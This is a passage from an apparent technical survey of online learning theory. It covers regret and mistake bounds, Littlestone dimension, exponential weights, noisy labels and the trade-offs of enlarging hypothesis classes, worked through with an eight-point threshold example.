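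The regret bound holds, but the learner keeps making mistakes. Suppose the weights stayed fixed for one cycle, and let p(x) be the probability of predicting 1 on question x. This probability equals the share of the weight on thresholds with a ≤ x, so it never decreases as x goes from 1 to 8. The learner errs on question 3 with probability 1 − p(3) and on question 7 with probability p(7). Since p(7) is at least p(3), these add up to at least 1. The same holds for questions 4 and 8, so the learner makes at least two mistakes per cycle on average, however it weights the thresholds.

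Letting the weights change during the cycle doesn't help this algorithm. Because e^(−ηx) is a convex function of x, 1 − ℓ + ℓe^(−η) is never less than e^(−ηℓ), so the total weight after T rounds is at least N · e^(−ηL). It is also at most N · e^(−ηL*), since no expert makes fewer than L* mistakes. Hence L ≥ L*, which means that exponential weights with a constant learning rate never makes fewer mistakes on average than the best expert. Over 1,000 cycles, it therefore makes at least 2,000 mistakes on average.

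This results from predicting by a vote of thresholds. A learner that memorises the answers avoids it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) uses such a learner to show that regret need not exceed the class's diameter when a fixed function supplies all the answers. The diameter is the largest number of points on which two hypotheses disagree, which is eight for the thresholds.

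### Infinite classes

The bound √(½ T ln N) is useless for an infinite class because ln N is infinite. Yet some infinite classes are easy to learn in the realizable case. For example, Littlestone's class of rules that output 1 at exactly one point has dimension d = 1 even when the set of points is all the whole numbers.

Ben-David and colleagues extended exponential weights to every class with a finite Littlestone dimension. The proof above doesn't require the experts to be fixed rules, so an expert can be any procedure that makes a prediction in each round. They looked for a finite set of procedures that covers every sequence of predictions the hypotheses could make on T questions, even though the learner doesn't know the questions in advance.

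The solution uses the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which makes at most d mistakes on any realizable sequence. There is one expert for every list of at most d rounds. Each expert runs its own copy of the algorithm and assumes that the copy errs in exactly the listed rounds, so it reverses the copy's prediction in those rounds and keeps it in all others. It then updates the copy's version space as if its own prediction were correct. The experts never use the true labels, which affect only the weight the learner gives each expert.

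For every hypothesis h and every sequence of questions, one of these experts makes exactly the same predictions as h. If the Standard Optimal Algorithm ran on the same questions with h supplying the answers, the sequence would be realizable, so the algorithm would err in at most d rounds. The matching expert is the one whose list contains exactly those rounds. It starts with the same version space as this hypothetical run. As long as the two version spaces agree, the algorithm makes the same prediction in both, and the expert reverses that prediction exactly when h disagrees with it. The expert therefore predicts what h predicts and updates its version space in the same way, so the two version spaces agree in every round.

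In the single-point class, the empty list gives an expert that always predicts 0. The list containing only round 5 gives an expert that predicts 0 in the first four rounds, predicts 1 in round 5, and after that predicts 1 only when the fifth question repeats. This expert matches any hypothesis whose special number first appears in round 5, and the empty list's expert matches any hypothesis whose special number never appears. Over T rounds, T + 1 experts are therefore enough to match the predictions of infinitely many hypotheses.

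In general, the number of experts is

N = C(T, 0) + C(T, 1) + … + C(T, d),

where C(T, j) is the number of ways to choose j rounds out of T. When d is at least 2, this is at most T^d, so ln N is at most d ln T. (When d is 1, N is T + 1, which makes a negligible difference.) One of the experts copies the best hypothesis, so low regret against the experts means low regret against H, and the bound becomes

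√(½ d T ln T).

This bound holds whatever the answers are, and it depends on the class only through d, the number that also gives the mistake bound in the realizable case. So if a class has a finite mistake bound when it contains the target, it can also be learned with sublinear regret when it doesn't.

For a small finite class, using the hypotheses themselves as experts is better. The nine thresholds have d = 3, so over 8,000 rounds the construction based on d would need about 85 billion experts instead of nine, and its regret bound would be 328 instead of 94.

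### Removing the logarithm

Ben-David and colleagues also showed that no learner can guarantee regret below a constant multiple of √(dT), which left a gap of a factor of √(ln T) between their upper and lower bounds. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) closed the gap in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* by proving that the best achievable regret is a constant multiple of √(dT).

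The extra logarithm comes from requiring an exact copy of every hypothesis, which takes more and more experts as T grows. Alon and colleagues instead start with rough copies and refine them, as Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026) explain in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*. For any fraction α, there is a probability distribution over predictors under which the rough copies of any hypothesis, meaning the predictors that disagree with it in at most αT rounds, have a total probability of at least (α/C)^d, where C is a constant. This bound doesn't depend on T, so it is no weaker for longer sequences.

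The proof approximates each hypothesis at finer and finer scales, such as α = 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on. At scale α, the logarithm of the number of copies needed is about d ln(C/α). Successive copies are both close to the hypothesis, so they differ from each other in only a small multiple of αT rounds. Each refinement therefore adds only about √(αT · d ln(C/α)) to the regret. These amounts shrink fast enough that their sum is a constant multiple of √(dT).

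Alon and colleagues reached this result by asking whether a random sample can represent a stream of data when the sample affects what comes later. For example, a navigation app measures traffic and then sends drivers to clearer routes, which changes the traffic. In their model, an adversary chooses each new item after seeing which earlier items were sampled. The sample represents the stream if every set in a given family has nearly the same frequency in both. This is possible exactly when the family has a finite Littlestone dimension d. A sample size proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is then enough to estimate every frequency to within ε, except with probability δ.

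### More than two possible answers

Many prediction problems have more than two possible answers. A language model, for instance, has one for every word. The Littlestone dimension extends to these problems if the two branches below each question in the tree can be labeled with any two different answers. But Ben-David and colleagues' experts rely on reversing a prediction, and with more than two answers an expert would also have to guess which of the others is right. The number of experts therefore grows with the number of possible answers, and is infinite if there are infinitely many answers.

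Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence*, avoided the guess by giving the experts some of the correct answers. Each expert again has a list of at most d rounds and runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm, but now it always predicts the algorithm's output and updates the version space only in the listed rounds, using the correct answers.

One of these experts does nearly as well as the best hypothesis, h. We can find this expert by going through the sequence and listing each round in which h is right and the algorithm is wrong, updating the version space only in those rounds. Each update keeps h in the version space, because h is right, and lowers the dimension by at least 1, because the algorithm is wrong. The dimension starts at d and can't fall below 0 while h remains, so the list has at most d rounds. The expert is right in every other round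 where h is right, so it makes at most d more mistakes than h. It can also make fewer mistakes than h, because it may be right where h is wrong.

Running exponential weights on these experts gives a regret of at most

d + √(½ T ln N),

where N is at most (eT/d)^d when T is at least d. The number of possible answers doesn't appear at all, so a class can be learned with sublinear regret exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

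This bound has the same extra logarithm that Alon and colleagues removed for two answers. Hanneke and colleagues asked whether it could be removed here too, and Ashkezari and Ben-David proved that it can. The proof was difficult because two experts can both do nearly as well as h and still predict very differently, since each can be right in different rounds where h is wrong. Successive approximations of h may therefore be far apart. Their proof limits these extra correct predictions by comparing each expert with the best that the learner could expect to do in each round. They disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the proof after they asked it to combine their earlier idea with Alon and colleagues' method, and that they checked and rewrote it.

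### The cost of computing it

The expert constructions show what is possible in principle, but they are hard to run. The number of experts grows roughly like T^d, and each one runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which must compare Littlestone dimensions in every round. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) explain in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* that these dimensions are hard even to approximate for finite classes, and that for some infinite classes with a finite dimension, no computer program can run the algorithm.

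Researchers have therefore studied learners that can access the class only by querying an oracle. The usual oracle takes a set of questions with answers and returns a hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on them, which is roughly the goal of ordinary training. Earlier methods achieved regret that grew almost as slowly as √T, but the number of queries could grow like T raised to a power exponential in d.

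Attias and colleagues reduce this number by discarding useless experts early. Many of the lists of rounds in Ben-David and colleagues' construction lead to prediction sequences that no hypothesis in H could produce. The new algorithm tracks the prediction sequences instead. In each round, it extends every remaining sequence with a 0 and with a 1, then uses a weaker oracle to drop any result that no hypothesis fits. The best hypothesis's predictions are never dropped, because that hypothesis fits them. Each remaining sequence's weight also reflects how many lists of rounds could still extend it, so the argument about total weight continues to hold.

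The number of surviving sequences depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points on which H produces every possible combination of answers. The VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension and can be much smaller. It is 1 for the thresholds, because no threshold answers 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. After t rounds, at most order t^VC sequences survive, and the total number of queries is of order T^(VC+1). In the eight-point example, at most nine sequences survive at any time, one for each threshold, compared with 85 billion experts in the original construction, and checking their extensions takes at most 18 queries per round.

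Learners that can access the class only through these oracles have mistake bounds exponential in d, even in the realizable case, and their regret grows accordingly. For some classes, this is unavoidable however many queries the learner makes.

Attias and colleagues also show that a learner can make fewer queries if it accepts more regret. For any c between 0 and 1, it can make on the order of T^(1 + c·VC) queries with regret that grows like T^(1 − c/2), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class. With a VC dimension of 1 and c = ½, for example, the queries grow like T^1.5 and the regret like T^0.75. The learner works from a random sample of the rounds, which Alon and colleagues' theorem guarantees will represent the rest.

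A learner that makes too few oracle queries can't achieve low regret. Attias and colleagues consider classes in which the domain is divided into blocks, and each hypothesis equals 1 on a single block and 0 elsewhere. These classes have a Littlestone dimension of 1, but the learner doesn't know how the domain is divided. The adversary presents new points from two hidden blocks, and labels the points from one block 1 and those from the other 0. Whenever the learner queries the oracle, the adversary switches to two blocks that the oracle has revealed nothing about. In every round without a query, the learner can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. The best hypothesis equals 1 on the block that supplied the most points labeled 1, and is correct on all of those points.

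With at most Q queries, the learner's expected regret is at least

T/(2(Q + 1)) − Q/2.

With a million rounds and 100 queries, for example, that is about 4,900 extra mistakes. If the number of queries stays fixed while T grows, regret grows in proportion to T, and the learner's error rate never falls to that of the best hypothesis.

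## Could a better algorithm bring back a finite number of mistakes?

No algorithm can guarantee a finite number of mistakes without further assumptions. An adversary can toss a coin for every answer, and then no algorithm is right more than half the time on average, while some hypothesis in the class will match the tosses a little better by luck. A finite bound is possible again if the best hypothesis makes only a limited number of mistakes. It is also possible for a finite class that contains the target, if the corrections are only occasionally false and at random.

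### Answers decided by coin tosses

Ben-David and colleagues turn the coin tosses into a lower bound on regret using the tree that defines the Littlestone dimension d. The adversary asks the question at the top of the tree m = T/d times in a row (assuming d divides T) and tosses a fair coin for each answer. It then follows the branch for the answer that came up more often and does the same with the next question. It reaches the bottom of the tree after d questions and T rounds.

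The learner makes T/2 mistakes on average, because earlier tosses carry no information about the next one. But some hypothesis gives the majority answer to all d questions, since every path through the tree fits a hypothesis. In m tosses, the majority answer comes up at least m/2 + √(m/8) times on average, by a result called Khinchine's inequality. On each question, the hypothesis therefore makes at least √(m/8) fewer mistakes than the learner, and over d questions the gap is at least

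d√(m/8) = √(dT/8).

This is an average over the tosses, so for any learner, at least one fixed sequence produces a regret this large.

In the threshold example, d = 3. With T = 8,000, the adversary asks question 4, then question 2 or 6, then an odd-numbered question, each about 2,667 times. The formula gives a regret of about 55, against the upper bound of 94 for exponential weights. Khinchine's inequality is slightly loose here. The average excess over m/2 is close to √(m/2π), so the learner makes about 62 extra mistakes. A better algorithm might therefore lower the guarantee from 94, but not below about 62, and both numbers grow like √T.

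The proof makes no assumption about how the learner works. Even a learner that has unlimited computing power, uses rules outside H and is given the adversary's whole strategy will be wrong half the time.

*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) applies these limits to a simplified model of text generation. A generator adds a 0 or 1 at each of s steps, and the last symbol is its answer. If no generator in the class fits all the answers, the best regret is at most of order √(Td log s), where d is the dimension of the class. It can't fall below order √T unless all the generators give the same final answers.

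If some generator does fit, showing the learner all the intermediate symbols brings the mistake bound down to d, however large s is. Doron-Arad and colleagues couldn't turn this mistake bound into a regret bound. Their learner treats any wrong intermediate symbol as a mistake, but the generator with the best final answers might reach them through steps that are nearly all wrong. Whether another learner can avoid this problem is an open question.

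### When the best hypothesis errs at most k times

The coin tosses cause the hypotheses, as well as the learner, to make mistakes. In the 8,000-round example, even the best threshold makes about 3,938 mistakes, so the proof does not show what happens when some hypothesis is nearly right.

Filmus and colleagues study this case by assuming the sequence is k-realizable, meaning the best hypothesis errs at most k times. If k is 0, this is the ordinary realizable case. For larger k, they relax the rule for which trees count, so that on every path some hypothesis must give all but at most k of the answers. The k-Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that counts, and it equals the best mistake bound for a deterministic learner.

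For the nine thresholds with k = 1, the maximum depth is 5. We can build a tree of depth 5 by taking the earlier depth-3 tree and asking each bottom question three times instead of once. At each bottom question, two thresholds that disagree on it both fit the first two answers. Whichever one agrees with the majority of the last three answers errs at most once. A tree of depth 6 is impossible because it would have 64 paths. Each threshold fits one path perfectly and six more with a single error, so nine thresholds cover at most 63.

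The matching learner is a version of the Standard Optimal Algorithm in which every hypothesis starts with a budget of k mistakes. Each mistake reduces a hypothesis's budget by 1, and the learner discards a hypothesis only if it errs with no budget left. For each question, the learner works out which hypotheses and budgets would remain after each answer, and predicts the answer that leaves the larger dimension. This dimension is now defined so that each hypothesis can err as often as its remaining budget allows. The old proof still works because each of the learner's mistakes lowers this dimension by at least 1.

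For any class with d at least 1, asking the bottom question 2k + 1 times forces a deterministic learner to make at least d + 2k mistakes in total. Filmus and colleagues show that the best bound is 2k + Θ(d) + O(√(kd)), where Θ(d) is between two constant multiples of d and O(√(kd)) is at most a constant multiple of √(kd).

Randomising roughly halves the cost. The adversary can then walk down a tree by tossing a coin at each branch, so the learner errs half the time and its expected mistakes are half the average length of a path. Filmus and colleagues prove that the best choice of tree, which may have paths of different lengths, gives the exact optimum. This optimum is

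k + Θ(√(kd) + d).

For two hypotheses that always disagree, such as the thresholds a = 1 and a = 9, the paper also gives an exact formula, k + (k + ½)·C(2k, k)/4^k.

| Mistakes k of the better hypothesis | Best deterministic bound | Best expected number with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 21 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 201 | 105.7 |

The general upper bound comes from a fact about how quickly the adversary can do its damage. Let M* be the best expected number of mistakes on sequences of any length. Filmus and colleagues show that little more than 2M* rounds are enough to force nearly all of them. So in Alon and colleagues' regret bound of order √(dT), they can replace T by a constant multiple of M*. For some constant C, this gives

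M* ≤ k + C√(dM*).

Solving for √M* gives √M* ≤ √k + C√d, and substituting this into the inequality gives M* ≤ k + C√(kd) + C²d.

For the lower bound, when k is larger than d, the adversary first plays the coin-toss strategy for k rounds. This makes the learner commit about √(kd/8) more mistakes than the best hypothesis. That hypothesis will usually have some of its k allowed mistakes left, and the adversary can then force the learner to make almost as many more mistakes as the hypothesis has left.

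### The same target can cost five mistakes or thousands

For a finite class of N hypotheses, Ben-David and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants. If the best hypothesis makes at most M mistakes, exponential weights with a suitable learning rate makes at most

M + √(2M ln N) + ln N

mistakes on average. The number of rounds doesn't appear. The learner multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 1/(1 + √(2 ln N / M)) whenever it errs. With nine thresholds, the bound gives the following.

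| Mistakes M of the best threshold | Weight kept after each mistake | Learner's expected mistakes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.2 |
| 10 | 60% | 18.8 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 2,096 |

When M is 0, the learner eliminates every threshold that errs and follows a random member of the version space. Because it randomises, it makes at most 2.2 mistakes on average, which is lower than Halving's bound of 3. At M = 2,000, the learner discounts a threshold much less for each error, and the best threshold's own mistakes make up nearly all of the total. This bound is lower than the one based on T when the best hypothesis is wrong less than about a quarter of the time.

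Suppose the target answers 1 on 6 and 7 and 0 elsewhere. The threshold a = 6 is wrong only on 8. If question 8 comes up once, M is 1, and the learner makes at most about 5.3 mistakes on average, even if the other questions continue forever. With the same target, if question 8 returns in every cycle of eight, a = 6 makes 1,000 mistakes in 8,000 rounds. The bound is then about 1,069 and keeps growing.

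So in the worst case, the learner makes finitely many mistakes exactly when the best hypothesis does. The adversary can force about k mistakes, and the total can't be much more than k if d is finite. For a developer correcting a system, this means that a rare exception that never returns causes a few extra mistakes, whereas one that makes up even 1% of the inputs can cause mistakes for as long as the system is in use.

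The learner doesn't need to know k in advance. Filmus and colleagues run the best algorithm for every value of k at once, treat these algorithms as experts, and combine them with a method called Squint. The expected total is then at most

k + O(√(kd log(k log d)) + d),

which is finite whenever k is, although nobody can name the number beforehand without knowing k.

### Randomly false corrections

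A sequence can also fail to be realizable because some of the corrections are false. If the target is in a class of N hypotheses and each correction is false independently with probability at most γ < 1/2, Ben-David and colleagues' bound still limits the number of mistakes, judged against the target, to ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).

The algorithm is again exponential weights, now with e^η = √((1 − γ)/γ). Ben-David and colleagues prove the bound by working backwards from the last round, but the same calculation works forwards. The logarithm of the ratio of the total weight of all hypotheses to the target's weight starts at ln N and can't fall below 0. In a given round, the learner's chance of a true mistake is v, the share of the weight on hypotheses that disagree with the target.

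If the correction is true, those hypotheses lose a factor of e^η relative to the target. If it is false, they gain the same factor. When the correction is false with probability p, the logarithm therefore changes on average by at most

v(pe^η + (1 − p)e^(−η) − 1) ≤ −v(1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).

So each true mistake lowers the logarithm by a fixed amount on average. The total drop can't exceed ln N, which gives the bound.

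The number of disagreements alone isn't enough to distinguish false corrections from a missing hypothesis. In 8,000 rounds with a quarter of the corrections false, the true threshold disagrees with about 2,000 corrections. When the target is the interval from 3 to 6, the best threshold also disagrees with 2,000. The bounds based on k are therefore about the same in both cases. But in the noisy case the learner makes at most about 16 true mistakes, because nearly all its disagreements come from false corrections. In the interval case, all 2,000 of the best threshold's errors are real.

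They differ in where the disagreements fall. The noise theorem allows the chance of a false correction to vary from round to round, but requires it to stay below one half in every round. The interval's corrections disagree with the threshold a = 3 only on 7 and 8, but they do so every time. The disagreement rate therefore exceeds the theorem's limit on those two questions, even though it averages only a quarter overall.

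Repeating a question can therefore reveal which problem the learner has. If someone asks question 7 a hundred times, random noise at a rate of ¼ leaves about 75 answers that agree with the true threshold. If the target is the interval instead, none of the hundred answers agrees with a = 3. This test fails if the person giving corrections has a misconception, because they will make the same false correction every time.

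*Online Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2024) calls this kind of error Massart noise and studies it for linear classifiers. The bound grows quickly as γ approaches one half. For nine thresholds, it is about 440 when γ is 45% and about 11,000 when γ is 49%. At one half, each correction is as likely to be wrong as right, and the bound is infinite.

*Robust Online Classification* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of noise. Each true answer can produce a range of distributions over what the learner sees. As long as the ranges for 0 and 1 stay a fixed distance apart, a finite class still has a bound proportional to ln N that doesn't depend on T.

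Infinite classes can lose the finite bound even under mild noise. One example is the class of rules that answer 1 at exactly one point, where a learner needs to make at most one mistake if all the corrections are true. Ben-David and colleagues have the adversary go through n points repeatedly. After a few passes, some wrong points will probably have received a false 1 every time, so the learner can't yet tell which point is the real one. This uncertainty lasts for a number of passes proportional to ln n, and in each pass the learner has a substantial chance of making a mistake. With T rounds available, the adversary can choose n large enough to force a number of mistakes proportional to ln T, which is far smaller than √T but grows without limit.

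### Learners that beat every hypothesis

All the lower bounds in this section concern the worst sequence an adversary can choose, and most sequences are easier. Suppose the target is again the interval from 3 to 6, and each question is a random whole number from 1 to 8. A learner that must commit to a threshold before seeing the question errs at least a quarter of the time on average, whichever threshold it picks. A learner that memorises the answers makes at most eight mistakes, so its regret over 8,000 rounds is almost 2,000 below zero.

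No learner can count on making fewer mistakes than the best hypothesis, because on a realizable sequence the best hypothesis makes none. Moran, Sharon and colleagues (2023) show in *List Online Classification* that a guaranteed advantage requires a more generous form of prediction, in which the learner names a short list of labels and is right if the list contains the correct one. A program that gives a doctor several possible diagnoses works this way. If the learner may use longer lists than the class requires for learning, it can sometimes guarantee negative regret, which they call "pride".

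Memorising works for the interval because the learner is improper, meaning it may predict with rules outside H. Improper learning can help even when the target is in the class. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) considers the class of rules that answer 1 at exactly one of infinitely many points. A deterministic proper learner has to pick one of these rules in every round, and the adversary can always ask about the point where that rule answers 1 and reveal 0 as the correct answer, so the learner is wrong every time. An improper learner can avoid these mistakes by using the rule that always answers 0, which isn't in the class.

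Randomising helps a proper learner but doesn't always restore a finite bound. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, prove that a randomised proper learner can keep its expected mistakes to order d log T on realizable sequences, and that for some classes no such learner can do better.

The example uses n = T/log T points, again with one rule for each point, and an adversary that always answers 0. If the learner picks uniformly among all n rules in every round, it errs with probability 1/n each round, so it makes log T mistakes in expectation over T rounds. If it instead eliminates each rule that has been wrong, its chance of error rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1) and so on with each elimination, and the expected total is also of order log T. Mixing the two strategies doesn't improve on this order.

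The thresholds are an exception because a majority vote among them is itself a threshold, so halving never has to leave the class. A threshold that outputs 1 on one question also outputs 1 on every larger question, so the majority vote does too. A proper learner can therefore achieve the bound of three mistakes when the target is a threshold.

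## Can the class be enlarged until it contains the target?

Realizability depends on both the target and the class. The rule that answers 1 on 3, 4, 5 and 6 is outside the class of thresholds, but a designer can give the learner a larger class that includes it. The mistake bounds then apply again, but they are higher, and for some very large classes infinite.

### From thresholds to intervals

An interval rule answers 1 on an unbroken run of numbers and 0 everywhere else. On eight points there are 37 such rules, counting the empty interval, which always answers 0. They include all nine thresholds. Halving makes at most 5 mistakes with this class (log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2), compared with at most 3 with the thresholds alone. The next table shows what happens when the questions run from 1 to 8.

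| Question | Intervals that give 1 | Intervals that give 0 | Prediction | Correct answer | Intervals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Halving errs on 3 and 7, as it did with the thresholds, but here the correction at 7 leaves one hypothesis, the target, instead of none. The learner therefore makes no more mistakes, however long the questions keep cycling.

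The designer could also skip the intervals and use all 256 functions on the eight points. Halving's mistake bound is then log₂ 256 = 8, or one per point. When a point comes up for the first time, exactly half of the remaining functions give each answer, so corrections at other points don't help. The learner is only memorising, and an opponent can make it err on all eight points.

| Class | Number of rules | Littlestone dimension d | Halving's bound if the target is in the class | Best rule's mistakes on the target 3 to 6 in 8,000 rounds |
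|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2,000 |
| Intervals | 37 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| All functions | 256 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Intervals are the better choice only if the designer has guessed the right kind of rule. If the target also had the value 1 at 8, no interval would match it. The designer would then need unions of up to two intervals, a class of 163 rules with a Halving bound of 7 mistakes. Unions of up to four intervals include all 256 functions.

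### What a larger class costs

Filmus and colleagues proved that the best expected number of mistakes is k + Θ(√(kd) + d), where k is the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes. Adding rules to a class may lower k and may raise d, but never the reverse. On the eight points, going from thresholds to intervals helps a great deal, because k falls by 2,000 and d rises by only 1. On larger domains, whether a larger class helps depends on how often the same exceptions come back.

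Let the domain be the natural numbers, and let the class contain every rule that answers 1 on at most m numbers. This class has dimension m. Suppose the target answers 1 on 50 numbers and each of them comes up r times. The best rule in the class is wrong on 50 − m of these numbers every time they come up, so it makes k = r(50 − m) mistakes.

If each number comes up once, k + d is 50 whatever m is. Each exception causes about one mistake whether or not the class allows for it, so enlarging the class helps almost not at all. If each number comes up 100 times, raising m by 1 lowers k by 100 and raises d by only 1.

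On an infinite domain, the class of all functions contains every possible target, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite. An opponent can ask a new question in every round and declare every prediction wrong. Because no question repeats, some function fits all the answers, and that function is in the class. The sequence is therefore realizable, even though the learner is wrong in every round.

Memorising does better if the questions come at random from a fixed distribution. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that on a countable domain, a learner that merely fits the data it has seen is consistent, meaning its error rate approaches the lowest possible. This works because any distribution on a countable domain puts nearly all its probability on finitely many points, and the learner eventually sees them all. But the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution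 as well as the target, so nobody can state that number beforehand.

Large neural networks can also memorise. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained standard image classifiers on photographs with random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce those labels almost perfectly. Researchers now tend to conclude that a network's size alone can't explain why it does well on new inputs, and they study which fit, of the many possible, training tends to produce.

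Fitting a finite list of corrections doesn't make the target realizable, because each list may need different network settings, and realizability requires a single setting that is right on every question that will ever come up. If a class can fit every labelling of n points, an opponent can force n mistakes on those points. So the ability to fit random labels is evidence that d is large, but leaves open whether k is small.

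### Targets that each cost finitely many mistakes

Lu worked out a middle case between a class with one fixed mistake bound and a class with no guarantee. The class is a union of countably many smaller classes H₁, H₂, H₃, …, each with a finite Littlestone dimension. The opponent must now fix the target before the first question, though it can still choose the questions as it goes. The learner then makes finitely many mistakes for any target in the union, but the number depends on the target and may have no upper limit across targets.

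The rules that answer 1 on only finitely many natural numbers form such a union. A learner can answer 0 on every new number and remember the exceptions, so it makes at most 50 mistakes on a target with 50 exceptions. But a target can have any finite number of exceptions, so no single mistake bound holds for every target in the class.

Lu's general algorithm runs one copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm for each H_n. It counts the mistakes each copy makes, including those in rounds when the learner follows a different copy. In every round, the learner follows the copy whose mistake count plus index n is lowest. Without the index, the learner could keep switching to new copies that hadn't yet made a mistake.

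Suppose the target is in H_k, which has dimension d_k. Copy k makes at most d_k mistakes, so its score never exceeds d_k + k, and the learner never follows a copy whose score is higher than d_k + k. The learner can therefore follow at most d_k + k copies and make at most d_k + k mistakes while following each, so it makes at most (d_k + k)² mistakes in total.

No other kind of class allows this guarantee. If a learner makes at most m(h) mistakes on each target h, we can group the hypotheses by the value of m(h). The learner makes at most n mistakes on every target in group n, so that group's dimension is at most n. The class is therefore a countable union of groups with finite dimension.

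The number of mistakes an opponent can force can depend on whether it must fix the target first. Thresholds at rational numbers between 0 and 1 are an example. An opponent who can delay the choice can contradict every prediction by halving intervals, as with real thresholds. But the intervals may close in on an irrational number, and then no rational threshold fits the whole infinite sequence. If the opponent has to choose a fraction at the start, the learner can list all the fractions and predict with the first one that fits the labels so far. If the target is at place k in the list, the learner makes at most k − 1 mistakes.

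How the designer divides the class affects the bound. Computer programs can compute only countably many rules, because each program is a finite string of bits. If every program has its own class, each class has dimension 0, but the class for a 100-bit program may be around position 2^100 in the sequence, which makes the bound useless. If H_n instead contains the rules with n-bit programs, it has at most 2^n members and a dimension of at most n. The learner then makes at most (100 + 100)² = 40,000 mistakes on a target with a 100-bit program. Lu calls this a trade-off between d_n and n, since a finer division lowers the dimensions but creates more classes.

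This union contains every computable target, so in principle a designer never needs to leave one out. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* similarly proves that Solomonoff prediction, a Bayesian method that gives more weight to shorter programs, makes only finitely many errors on any computable sequence. But no computer can run the method exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever produce an answer. Lu's theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to make the predictions.

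The thresholds at all real numbers between 0 and 1 can't be divided into countably many classes of finite dimension. Wu and Santhanam (2020) prove in *Prediction with Eventual Almost Sure Guarantees* that drawing the questions uniformly at random from between 0 and 1 doesn't help. After n questions, the next one has about a 2/n chance of falling in the gap where the threshold could still lie. If the threshold is also random, the learner's best guess in that gap is wrong a quarter of the time, so its chance of a mistake is about 1/(2n). The expected number of mistakes is therefore about seven in the first million rounds, and it grows very slowly but without limit.

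*Non-uniform Consistency of Online Learning with Random Sampling* (2021) shows that, when questions are random and answers are yes or no, a learner can be sure of making only finitely many errors exactly when the class is "effectively countable". This means that there is a countable list of rules such that every rule in the class agrees with one on the list, except on a set of questions that has probability zero.

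If the target lies outside the whole union, the learner is back to a regret bound. Lu gives an algorithm whose expected regret against any hypothesis in H_n is at most of order

(√d_n + log n)√T,

ignoring other logarithms. The term log n is the price of not knowing which of the infinitely many classes contains the best hypothesis. For a class that is not a countable union of this kind, no learner can guarantee regret of order T^(1−ε) for any ε above zero, even if the constant may depend on the hypothesis.

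This regret bound is still useful when the union contains rules very close to the target. If the target is an irrational threshold and the questions are random, there are rational thresholds with error rates as close to zero as we like. In the long run, the learner's error rate is no higher than that of any rational threshold, so it falls to zero, even though the learner may never stop making mistakes.

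### Deciding when to stop testing

Knowing that a system's mistakes will end at some unknown point is little help in deciding when to stop testing it. The number of mistakes depends on the target, and a tester who knew the target would have little need to test. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* quotes the objection that only a guarantee with a sample size fixed in advance is useful in this sense. Santhanam, Anantharam and colleagues (2014), in *Data derived weak universal compression*, make a similar complaint about estimation. Even if an estimator is certain to converge to the truth, it may be unclear at every sample size how well it is doing.

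Wu and Santhanam therefore define a stronger guarantee for data that come from a random process. At some point the learner must declare that it has finished, and the probability that it makes a mistake afterward must be below a level η that the tester chooses.

On the eight points this is easy if the questions are uniformly random. After 51 questions, the chance that at least one of the eight numbers has not yet come up is below 1%, so a learner that memorises the answers can stop then with 99% confidence, whatever the target is. If an opponent chose the questions, it could hold one number back.

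No such stopping rule exists for the rational thresholds, although the mistakes are certain to end. Suppose the target is ½ and the learner declares after n random questions that its mistakes are over. Another rational threshold, close enough to ½, would very probably have produced the same n answers and so the same declaration. Eventually a question falls between the two thresholds. The learner's prediction there is wrong for one of them, so its chance of a later error can't be small for both.

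Wu and Santhanam (2021), in *Prediction with Finitely many Errors Almost Surely*, show that a stopping rule exists if the class splits into countably many parts that meet two conditions. Within each part, a fixed number of samples must be enough to make later errors unlikely, and it must eventually be possible to tell from the data whether the truth lies in that part. The rational thresholds fail the second condition because data from one threshold never rule out others extremely close to it. When the samples are independent draws from one distribution, the conditions are also necessary. The paper leaves the full answer open for other kinds of data, which would include a conversation where each message depends on the last.

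Accepting a low error rate makes the tester's task much easier. Wu and Santhanam prove that, for practically any target and any ε above zero, a learner can eventually declare with the chosen confidence that its current rule errs on less than a fraction ε of random questions. The learner doesn't need to know what kind of rule the target is, because it can test candidates on fresh questions. For example, a rule that errs on at least one in a thousand questions has less than a 1% chance of getting 4,603 fresh questions right in a row. If the learner tests many candidates, it has to set a stricter standard for each. The result holds only while the questions come from the same distribution.

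So random testing can establish that errors are rare, even for classes where no test could establish that they are over.

### Adding reasoning steps

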